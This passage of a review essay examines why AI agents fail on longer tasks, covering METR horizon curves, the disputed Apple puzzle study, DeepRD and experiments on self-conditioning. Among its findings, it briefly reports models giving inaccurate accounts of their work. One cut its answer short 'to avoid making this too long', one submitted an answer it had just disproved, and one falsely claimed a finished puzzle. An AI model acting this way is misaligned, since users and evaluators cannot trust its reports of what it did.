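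β is 1 or less if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR originally found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which is the range where the ambiguity arises.

The same limit applies to Hamilton's fits. An overall Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6. Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on each task, varied the difficulty across tasks, and got a fitted shape of 0.53. So we would also expect constant hazards on tasks of mixed difficulty to produce the pattern that persuaded Ord, a shape below 1 for model after model.

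For the same reason, a curve that falls more slowly than the constant-error baseline is poor evidence that errors stay constant or become rarer as a task goes on.

### What a second run adds

METR's agents attempt each task several times, and how often the attempts agree provides information that the average success rate leaves out. In the example above, the chance that both of two runs succeed on a one-hour task is 0.905², or 0.82, if the task is easy and 0.368², or 0.14, if it is hard. These are also the chances that a single run succeeds on an easy or hard two-hour task. For a one-hour task chosen at random, the chance that both runs succeed is therefore about 48%, the same as the overall success rate at two hours in the table.

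With constant hazards, requiring two successful runs of a task lowers the success rate as much as doubling the task's length. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. A different result would suggest that the hazard changes. For example, if all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the hazard fell as the table suggests, two runs of a one-hour task would both succeed about 40% of the time (0.64²), but single runs would not drop to that rate until about 2.9 hours, rather than 2.

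By Zhao's general rule, if the hazard within each task has shape *k*, requiring two successes is equivalent to multiplying the task's length by 2^(1/*k*). The table below applies the rule to three agents with identical horizon curves (β = 0.8), each tested on tasks at its 50% horizon.

| Hazard within each task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed | Length at which one run does as badly |
|---|---|---|---|
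| Falling (*k* = 0.8) | 50% | 33% | 2.4 times the horizon |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 50% | 36% | 2 times the horizon |
| Rising (*k* = 2) | 50% | 43% | 1.4 times the horizon |

When repeated runs of the same task mostly end the same way, this suggests that the error rate rises as the task goes on. If the rate rises steeply at some point, the agent completes almost every run of a task that ends before that point and almost no runs of a task that ends after it. Average success can still decline smoothly with length if the steep rise comes at different points in different tasks.

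In METR's data, repeated runs by the same AI system on the same task usually have the same outcome. METR reports that GPT-5, whose time horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of all sets of repeated runs by one system on one task were unanimous. The figure would have been about 60% if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the system and how long the task takes people.

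Zhao also points to an analysis of the same data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who estimated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. Under a constant hazard, that length would be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon, but on average it was a little under half.

### What the repeated runs suggest

Zhao applied the two-run test to both of METR's public data releases. The original has 170 tasks and the later one, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228. The releases share 155 tasks and some runs, so they are not independent. For each model, Zhao estimated 1/*k* with a 95% interval. A value above 1 means that the hazard falls as a task goes on, and a value below 1 means that it rises.

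No model had an interval entirely above 1 in either release, so the repeated runs give no evidence that the hazard falls. Zhao calls this a failure to detect a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence that the hazard doesn't fall.

For the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely below 1. The table shows how many there were under different choices of data.

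| Data used | Original release | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | no result | 0 of 6 |

In the original release, GPT-5's estimate for 1/*k* was 0.27 (interval 0.12 to 0.48). Requiring it to succeed twice lowered its chance of success about as much as making the task a fifth longer. Under a constant hazard, the effect would have matched doubling the task's length. All five models in that release date from 2025, so the strongest evidence comes from systems that are no longer at the frontier.

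These numbers depend on several assumptions, the most fragile of which is that the outcomes of different runs on a given task are independent. Runs launched together may share a faulty server, for example, and fail together. Their outcomes would then agree for reasons unrelated to the task, which could be mistaken for a rising hazard. To reduce this risk, Zhao repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, where a gap of at least an hour between start times marked a new batch.

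All five strong models in the original release passed this stricter version. But it would still miss a problem shared by several batches, and the data can't rule one out. Raising these models' estimates to 1 would require a leftover correlation between runs of 0.57 to 0.77. When Zhao tried to measure the extra correlation within batches for these models, the interval ran from −0.43 to 0.82, which is too wide to be reassuring.

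The method also assumes that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, that the choice of which tasks to rerun did not depend on earlier results, and that single-run success follows METR's log-logistic curve. Zhao proves a version of the test that doesn't require the hazard to have a Weibull form, but it still assumes METR's curve. The paper is a single-author preprint. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, coding and drafting, and reports checking the proofs and results personally. For now, the mathematical point about horizon curves deserves more confidence than the estimates because it follows from long-established results.

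The bottom rows of the table are the biggest reason for caution. In Time Horizon 1.1, the result for strong models disappears when the analysis uses only tasks with measured human times or only tasks with estimated ones. Each subset has less data, but the estimates of 1/*k* also change. Across all models that Zhao could analyse, the median of 1/*k* was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with measured times only and 0.98 with estimated times only.

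Both the measured and the estimated human times are rough. In the later release, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In METR's analysis of the noise, 80% of individual human attempts fell within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fell within a factor of four. Such random error would probably not create a false rise in the hazard, since Zhao shows that it pushes 1/*k* up, towards a falling hazard. If the tasks with measured times differ in kind from those with only estimates, that difference could push 1/*k* either way.

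### A rising hazard or a poor measure of difficulty?

Even if all these assumptions hold, a value of 1/*k* below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that agents deteriorate as they work. Reading *k* as a change within a task assumes that a task that takes a person one hour is like the first hour of a two-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR's data can't test it, because METR never gave an agent the same task at two lengths.

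Without the prefix assumption, the result means only that the likelihood of failure grows faster than the time a human needs for the task. This would happen if mistakes compounded, but also if longer tasks required rarer knowledge or cleverer ideas. In the second case, the agent might be no more likely to make a mistake in the last minute of a task than in the first.

The test could be badly misleading in an extreme case. An agent that can't read a certain file format but is otherwise flawless would fail every run of any task that involves the format and succeed at every other task. Repeated runs of a task would always have the same result, so the chance of two successes would equal the chance of one. The estimate of 1/*k* would then go to zero, which indicates an infinitely steep rise, even though the agent's work never gets worse as it goes along. Its failures would come from missing knowledge,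 an ordinary limit on capability.

There is direct evidence that the time a task takes humans is a loose guide to its difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 systems and compared it with the human time. Difficulty rose with human time overall, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard per human minute. If the hazard were constant, a system that succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks should succeed on only 21% of thirty-minute tasks, because the longer task is like fifteen of the shorter ones in a row.

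Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths, and running each version repeatedly, to tell a rising hazard from a poor measure of difficulty. A researcher could make versions of an eight-hour software project that end after one, two and four hours of human work. Planting a mistake partway through would help show whether errors lead to further errors or the agent repairs them. Software projects are hard to divide this way, but the running-sum task is easy to shorten because the first fifty words of a hundred-word list are already a complete task.

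## Did the best-known collapses show failed reasoning or a flawed test?

The Tower of Hanoi is just as easy to shorten. To move ten discs, a player must first move the top nine out of the way, so a ten-disc solution begins with a complete nine-disc solution. The best-known dispute about depth failures is also about this puzzle. In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that leading reasoning models never solved it beyond a certain number of discs. Critics replied within weeks that the test was largely at fault.

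### What the Apple study found

The study used four puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a target pattern by moving one top block at a time. The researchers made each puzzle bigger by adding discs, checkers, actor–agent pairs or blocks. A simulator checked the moves in order, and a single illegal move failed the whole solution.

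"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model behind it. Each model had 25 attempts at every puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. All of the models scored zero on large ones. Two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini also scored zero on large puzzles in separate tests.

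As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought, but close to the size at which accuracy reached zero, they began to write shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left. The shortening was most pronounced in o3-mini and milder in Claude. The researchers also put the standard recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and the collapse came at about the same size.

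Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as the number of moves rose, but this pattern didn't hold between puzzles. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi problems that take about 100 moves, and consistently failed River Crossing problems that take about 10. Claude solved Tower of Hanoi with five discs (31 moves) almost every time but failed River Crossing with three actor–agent pairs (11 moves). Depth can't explain why the puzzle with fewer moves was harder. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing examples with more than two pairs are scarce on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

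### Did the models run out of room?

Tower of Hanoi solutions soon become very long. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment for which Claude Opus did most of the writing, estimates that each move takes about ten tokens to print. On that estimate, the final list of moves would use up this much of the 64,000-token budget:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of the budget |
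|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

No model could print a thirteen-disc solution, so failures at that size and above are not evidence about reasoning. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also put the ceiling at about 13 discs and claim that this matches the reported failures. But most of the models had collapsed before nine discs. Even 20,000 tokens of thinking plus a nine-disc solution would use less than half the token budget.

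Lawsen's original calculation fitted the results better. It assumed that a model rewrites the full list of moves at each step of its reasoning, which would cap it at six or seven discs. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the comment, conceding that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen's revised argument is that models stop before the limit forces them to. In a replication posted on Twitter, one model ended its answer with "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

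A reply like that is hardly an attempt at the task. Harding and Sharadin's method would discard it, while the Apple scoring counts it as a failure. Khan and colleagues compare the shorter chains of thought near the collapse to a person sensibly giving up on a hopeless task. That may explain the drop in effort, but token counts alone can't distinguish giving up from failing to see how much work the problem needs.

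Stopping early also can't explain a wrong move in the middle of a list. With ten discs, Claude's first error often came at around move 100 of 1,023. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a similar case in Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, on the seven-disc puzzle. The model was correct up to move 22, then tried to put disc 5 on top of disc 3. It made invalid moves for another 40 steps and wrote at move 63 that all the discs had reached the target peg. The full solution takes 127 moves, so the model had plenty of room to write it.

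Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and started each new prompt from the position the model had just reached. In ten attempts at each size from three to ten discs, it still failed consistently from about eight, so the cap on the length of a single reply can't explain those failures. But eight discs still took at least 255 correct moves in all, and the model had to work out from each position how far through the solution it was, which it would not need to do if it wrote the whole list in one go.

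They also had two copies of the model take turns and share a record of the moves. This setup did worse and began to struggle at four discs. In most runs the pair made no illegal moves but went back and forth indefinitely without reaching the goal. The pair failed to choose moves that made progress, whereas Qwen3-4B had lost track of what was on the pegs.

### Does the collapse beat the constant-error baseline?

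Khan and colleagues also object that a small, steady error rate would ruin long solutions. Lawsen makes a similar calculation but doubts that it applies, because the calculation assumes that models can't recognise their limits and adapt to them. Whether 25 straight failures rule out a constant error rate depends on the exact success rate at smaller sizes, as the earlier comparison of seven and ten discs showed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues note that the original paper shows those rates only as plots, so the published accuracies don't settle the question.

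The position of the first error is more informative. The first 255 moves of the shortest fifteen-disc solution are a complete eight-disc solution, apart from the names of the pegs. A model with a constant error rate per move should therefore be equally likely to make an error in the first 50 moves of either puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues found that models sometimes failed before move 50 with fifteen discs, although they made more than 100 correct moves with eight.

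If errors only sometimes come sooner in bigger puzzles, the cause could be chance. But if they regularly come sooner, the error rate is not constant. Gradual deterioration as the moves pile up couldn't explain the difference either, because at move 50 the model has written 50 moves whatever the puzzle's size. The size would have to affect the model from the start, perhaps by leading it to think less before it begins its answer.

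### Impossible crossings and unclear instructions

The most damaging objection to the Apple study concerns its River Crossing puzzle, which has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Lawsen, and also Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, found that the study included such cases and scored the models as failing them. Those failures are therefore not evidence of a collapse in reasoning. The appendix of the paper's latest version gives five pairs as the upper limit for a three-person boat, but the main text still mentions no limit.

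This objection doesn't apply to Claude's failure with three pairs in a two-person boat, because that puzzle has a solution. But the failure may reflect a weakness of Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than of reasoning models in general. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings, ten times each, it had little difficulty with the two-person puzzles.

Gemini also reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs in a four-person boat, which takes nearly 200 crossings. This is weak evidence of deep reasoning, because a four-person boat allows a very simple method. One pair stays in the boat and ferries the others across one pair at a time, finishing in 197 crossings. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the method never breaks the rule, and the model only needs to find the pattern once and keep count.

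The hardest puzzles for Gemini were those with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, which have far shorter solutions but very few valid ones. Gemini struggled to find a solution among many dead ends, while adding repetitive steps did little harm. This result undermines the idea that a model fails whenever a problem needs enough moves. It doesn't show how Gemini would do on a long task where each step differs from the last.

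Blocks World has a smaller fault. The prompt asks for the minimum sequence of moves, but the simulator accepts any valid sequence. Lawsen points out that good solutions are quick to find, while finding the shortest is computationally hard. A model that followed the prompt literally was therefore solving a harder problem than the one the simulator checked. The Checker Jumping prompt also asks for the minimum, but this makes no difference because checkers can't move backwards, so every solution has the same number of moves.

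### Asking for a program instead

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a short program that would print the fifteen-disc solution, instead of listing the 32,767 moves. The models succeeded with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give firm figures.

This shows that the models can write down the algorithm, perhaps from memory, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. If they already knew it, Apple's finding that putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help is less surprising. But Lawsen goes too far in concluding that their reasoning was intact. When a model writes a program, the computer carries out the moves and keeps track of the discs, which is what the models had failed to do. The two results are consistent if the models knew the algorithm but couldn't reliably carry it out themselves.

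Khan and colleagues at Pfizer argue more broadly that the study measured the handicap of working without tools. Without a code interpreter, o4-mini failed River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat, and in some runs it answered that the puzzle was "logically impossible". With Python, it solved that puzzle and one with twenty pairs and a four-person boat.

The five-pair comparison is the useful one because only the tool changed. The twenty-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds because it allows the ferrying method, and Gemini managed five times as many pairs when asked for the moves directly. All this evidence comes from a few saved conversations.

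Access to a tool was not always enough. GPT-4o, with the same interpreter, solved the five-pair puzzle by exhaustive search but failed the twenty-pair one because it ran a flawed plan without detecting the flaw. o4-mini also began with a bad plan, but it tested the plan in Python and switched to another when it failed. The interpreter handled the bookkeeping, but the model still had to choose a method and check it. The performance of o4-mini with Python is the relevant measure for someone deciding whether to use the two together, but it doesn't explain why the model failed alone.

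### A test with shorter answers

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, tried to avoid these problems with a dataset called DeepRD. They objected to the Apple puzzles because some solutions grow exponentially and models can solve them by writing code. In DeepRD, models must find a path through a network of one-way connections, and the work grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

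In one example, node 5 leads to nodes 4 and 3, node 4 leads to 1, and node 3 leads to 6. To get from 5 to 6, a model has to choose between 4 and 3 as its first step. Looking one connection ahead doesn't help, but looking two ahead shows that 3 is right. The problem therefore has a lookahead of 2, the number of rounds of search needed to identify the correct next step. It also has two branches, the number of choices at the start.

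Lookahead can differ greatly from the distance to the goal. In a chain where every node leads to only one other, the next step is always obvious, so the lookahead is 1 even if the goal is a thousand nodes away.

This distinction exposed a weakness in an earlier benchmark, NLGraph. Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated that its hard problems had an average lookahead of at most about 1.8, so the high scores on them, 99% for o3-mini and 96% for DeepSeek-R1, are weak evidence that reasoning models had mastered the task. DeepRD's problems have lookaheads from 2 to 800, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches and ten problems for each combination. DeepRD also restates each network as a set of facts in made-up words, such as "If someone is imuack then they are detmi", and asks for the next step of a proof. The made-up words make it unlikely that a model has seen the problem before.

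The reasoning models' accuracy dropped abruptly once the problems were complex enough. The drop on the main problems could be a failure of search, since a large lookahead requires a model to follow several routes before choosing one.

The chains are better evidence about depth. They run from 2 to 1,536 steps, and a model only has to keep finding the next connected node, with no branches to choose between. Accuracy still fell sharply as the chains got longer. The main objections to the Apple puzzles don't apply here, because every chain has a solution and, at Lawsen's figure of ten tokens a step, even the longest path would take about 15,000 tokens to print. Rameshkumar and colleagues chose the task partly so they could raise its complexity while keeping the context to a reasonable size.

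But a longer chain also means a longer list of connections. At each step, the model has to find one connection among 1,536 instead of ten, so the steps themselves may get harder. A researcher could control for this by keeping the list the same and moving the goal further along it, much as Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked questions of different depths about programs of equal size.

Rameshkumar and colleagues instead attribute the failures to problems more complex than those typical of the models' training. Most of the real proofs and knowledge networks they examined fell within the range that reasoning models handle well. A few did not, such as a question about asteroids that would take 177 steps to answer from a public database. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses a modified version of DeepRD for training, partly because real problems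 with a very large lookahead are too rare.

The models in the Apple and DeepRD experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so their breaking points are a poor guide to where current models fail. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, a more recent paper by Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, refines the measurement of depth by varying the number of steps from 5 to 50 while holding the task's other features fixed, with 40 trials at each depth.

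*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measures a proof's depth by its longest path, much as Dziri and colleagues did. On one problem, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 found a short, direct proof that improved on the one from Vampire, an automated theorem prover. A problem may therefore be shallower for a strong model than the known solution suggests.

### What the end of an output can reveal

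This dispute would have been shorter if researchers had routinely reported whether the model ended each answer itself or hit the token limit. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026), a small workshop study, proposes this as a way to separate running out of tokens from a failure of reasoning with almost no extra work.

Rathva gave 15 competition mathematics problems to three reasoning models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Rathva attributes eight of the 11 errors (73%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 91%) to truncation, where the limit cut off a sound approach. Two were deductive errors, in which the models reached the same wrong answer through the same invalid step. The last category, override, rests on one case, in which a model disproved its own answer but submitted it anyway.

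So many attempts were truncated mainly because the budget was small, about a sixteenth of the Apple study's. Only 12 of the 45 attempts finished on their own. Rathva reports that 11 of those 12 were correct, which would make finishing a strong sign that the answer was correct. But the same slides describe a problem on which all three models finished and answered 196, when the correct answer was 756. That would mean at least three of the finished attempts were wrong, so the figures can't all be right.

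The override case shows that truncation can hide a reasoning failure. On a problem whose answer is 797, QwQ-32B ran out of tokens at a limit of 4,096, and the failure seemed to be a simple lack of capacity. With a limit of 8,192, it completed its reasoning, proposed 34, correctly showed that 34 was wrong, and then submitted 34 anyway with 505 tokens left.

A model can also hit the limit because it reasons badly. If it goes round in circles, as the two copies of Gemini did, it will exhaust any budget. A natural ending rules out a hard cutoff, but the model may still have abbreviated its answer, as one did when it wrote that it would stop there.

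Knowing why a model stopped is more useful if we also know where it made its first mistake. If every step is correct up to the cutoff, the researcher can raise the limit and see whether the model finishes. If the model makes an illegal move long before the limit, a higher limit would not have prevented it. Claude's errors around move 100 of the ten-disc puzzle are of this kind, so they need another explanation.

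## If a model can do each step, why does the whole chain fail?

Claude made about a hundred correct moves before its first error on the ten-disc puzzle, so it could evidently make moves of that kind. Researchers first measured the gap between doing each step and completing the whole chain on chains of only two steps. A model may know that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that Boyne was born in 1971, yet give the wrong year when asked what year the book's author was born.

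In 2022, Press and colleagues used the term "compositionality gap" for the share of cases in which a model answers both sub-questions correctly but gets the combined question wrong. They tested the GPT-3 family on two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopaedic topics. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) recounts that larger models improved faster on the single-step questions than on the combined ones, so the gap did not shrink with size.

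The gap between doing each step and doing the whole chain shrinks in newer models, but slowly. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it on four tasks with 100 examples each. The gap fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter one, but the 70-billion-parameter model did as well as the largest. Reasoning models had smaller gaps than ordinary models of the same generation. DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, against 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and o4-mini had 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o.

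A gap can appear even if a model has no trouble combining facts. Suppose it recalls each of two facts 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. Even when it has just answered both sub-questions correctly, it will recall both facts for the combined question only 81% of the time, a gap of 19%.

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove this effect by asking about each fact in several wordings and keeping only questions whose facts the model got right every time. This stricter check removed 15% to 44% of the cases that the usual one accepts, but lowered the measured failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Three models with almost equally stable knowledge of the facts failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the remaining two-fact questions. Each model had only 17 to 25 such questions, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

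A model's ability to combine facts can also be trained separately. When Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on combined questions, its failures on four-fact questions fell by 45 to 62 points, while the stability of its knowledge changed by only 1 to 3. The improvement carried over only weakly to depths not included in the training. Letting the model use a chain of thought cut failures to between a third and a fifth of their former rate, which suggests that much of the gap comes from having to answer immediately.

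A model may not answer a two-step question in two steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer in the internal activity of a small Llama 3 model. When the model translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, they found the English opposite there. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. Accuracy depended only weakly on whether the intermediate answer appeared. If the model goes straight from the film to the year, its ability to name the director is a poor predictor of whether it will get the year right.

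### Supplying the knowledge and the plan

The running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues avoids most of these difficulties, because the table supplies the knowledge and each incoming word supplies the next step of the plan. If a model still fails on long lists, the cause can't be missing knowledge or bad planning.

Sinha and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion. Each model did 100 runs, with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Task accuracy then fell quickly, and even the best model, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% within 15 turns.

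The constant-error baseline could also produce this short horizon. A model with a constant error rate of 4.5% per step would have a 50% horizon of 15 steps, and it would make only four or five mistakes in 100 first turns. The stronger evidence against the baseline is that step accuracy, which Sinha and colleagues measured at every turn, fell as the runs went on.

METR's horizon curves compare different tasks at different lengths, but this study followed the same runs from beginning to end. Every run continued after a mistake and still counted towards step accuracy at later turns, so the sample couldn't shift towards easier runs over time. If each run had its own constant error rate, average step accuracy would have stayed level.

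Later steps may still be harder in themselves, because the totals grow from one or two digits to typically three by turn 100. When Sinha and colleagues tested the components separately, models stayed nearly perfect at looking up values and at adding two new numbers. Their accuracy slowly fell when they had to add each number to a running total, though not as much as on the full task. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the total while also looking up values.

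Models can sometimes carry a value forward through many steps without error. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records one at a time, numbering each. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never got the number wrong. Serval calls this counter trivial, because writing 1, 2, 3 may only require continuing a pattern. But the count broke down in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text came before each record. The study is small and has a single author, but it suggests that the number of dependent steps matters less than what each step demands and what else is in the context.

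### Rewriting the model's history

Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the fall in step accuracy. Models might get worse as the context grows, whatever it contains, or they might make more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes are in the context, which is called self-conditioning. Ordinary runs can't be used to separate these explanations, because a longer run contains both more text and more mistakes.

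So the researchers rewrote the model's side of the conversation and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

1. They first made every earlier reply correct. Any fall in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 could then not be due to earlier mistakes, and they attributed it to the length of the context.
2. They then made a chosen share of the earlier replies wrong, in the same format. The context was about as long as before, so any further loss at turn 100 had to come from the mistakes in it.

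As an invented example, suppose a model is right 99% of the time at turn 1, 90% at turn 100 after a correct history, and 60% at turn 100 after a history in which half the replies are wrong. Length would account for nine points of the drop, and self-conditioning for the other 30.

Both effects appeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even with a correct history, and it fell further as the share of wrong replies in that history rose. The further drop is easier to interpret because it compares the same turn under different histories. The drop with a correct history may reflect larger totals as well as longer context.

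Larger models were more accurate over long tasks. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no mistakes. But they still got worse as the share of wrong replies in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training models to predict the next token, since the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. The same tendency helps a model learn a new task from a few correct examples.

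An experiment of this kind is much better evidence of self-conditioning than a tendency for errors to occur together. In the reasoning traces of Guo and colleagues, the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a mistake. Differences in difficulty between problems could produce almost the same figures without any self-conditioning. Suppose models make mistakes on 12% of steps in a fifth of the problems and 1% of steps in the rest, and no mistake influences another. The error rate would then be 3.0% after a correct step and 9.3% after a mistake, because a step that follows a mistake is more likely to be from a hard problem.

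### Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake

Task accuracy counts a run as a failure from its first mistake onwards. Until then, the model's history contains no mistakes for it to condition on. So self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns, or why any other model's horizon in this experiment was short. It can only explain why models keep getting worse after their first mistake. Similarly, Guo and colleagues point out that their limit on success depends only on error rates after a correct history.

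The first mistake must have another cause, such as an ordinary rate of error, a longer context or a harder addition. The larger models in the study had longer horizons, so whatever causes the first mistake does become less common as models get larger.

Self-conditioning matters more when a task allows repairs. A model that makes one error and recovers may still finish a software project, but if that error makes further errors likely, it may never recover. But a mistake can also persist without producing new ones. Serval made one of Qwen3-8B's numbers in the ledger ten too high, and 16 to 20 steps later the count was still ten too high in all 20 runs. The model kept counting correctly from the wrong number, so its step accuracy was unaffected. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

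### What thinking changes

Sinha and colleagues repeated the altered-history experiment on Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, and self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong.

The paper offers two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to get the task right instead of continuing the text in front of it. Or removing earlier chains of thought from the context, which is standard for these models, may help each turn start fresh. The experiments don't separate the two effects. Prompting Gemma 3 models to write out their working did not remove self-conditioning, but those models lacked the reinforcement learning, and their earlier working stayed in the context.

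The researchers noticed that the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers, so the models presumably got each total by adding up the words again from the start. This prevents errors in old totals from affecting new ones, but it also means the models weren't carrying a total forward, which is what the experiment was meant to test. Starting over works only because all the words are still in the context. If the previous total were the only record of the earlier steps, the model would have to rely on it.

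Telling models to check their work was less effective. Gemma 3 models did better at first when prompted to recheck the total at each turn, but the extra text used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped Gemma 3 12B more. This removes old mistakes but also shortens the context, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

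Errors in the context can still make reasoning models less accurate. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems, each with a failed attempt, and told them to check the attempt before solving the problem from scratch. On ten hard competition problems, one failed attempt lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 41% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 lost less than one point on those problems and about six on a set from the following year. Labelling the attempt as wrong did not remove the effect.

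This is not quite self-conditioning, because the failed attempts often came from a different model. But Qwen3-32B was unaffected by wrong totals in one study and badly affected by wrong solutions in the other. A likely reason is that a worked solution suggests an approach to the problem, while a bare number is easy to ignore. Cheng and colleagues found that in a number puzzle called the Game of 24, models' new solutions were structured like the failed ones they were given.

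### How far can models go in one turn?

Thinking also lets a model take many more steps before it replies. Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once and searched for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words. The table shows results for some of the reasoning models, all from 2025. The last column gives the error rate that would produce the same result under the constant-error baseline.

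| Model | Longest list | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 step in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These lengths are approximate because the researchers ran each frontier model only 20 to 50 times. They also gave a model the same amount of computation in parallel, by taking a majority vote among several immediate answers. This helped only slightly, so the benefit seems to come from working in sequence.

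*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model working through MD5, a standard algorithm for computing a file's checksum, in 196 dependent tool calls. The method compares repeated answers to make the arithmetic more reliable, so it does not test a model working alone. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. The score fell less when the model used Codex CLI, a coding tool. These tasks require knowledge of physics, planning and execution, so a weakness in any of them could explain the decline.

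### A lack of ability or a separate mechanism?

The effect of model size supports an explanation based on ability. Small and large models were about equally accurate on the first step and had the same plan and table, yet the larger models completed more steps before failing. The simplest explanation is that the larger models made fewer mistakes per step, but 100 first turns were too few to show the difference.

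Self-conditioning fits that explanation less well. It remained in models with hundreds of billions of parameters and disappeared in much smaller thinking models, so something other than size must control it, and it has its own remedy. Under the fourth and fifth of the six tests set out earlier, this is evidence of a separate mechanism, although the altered histories show only the models' behavior, not what happens inside them.

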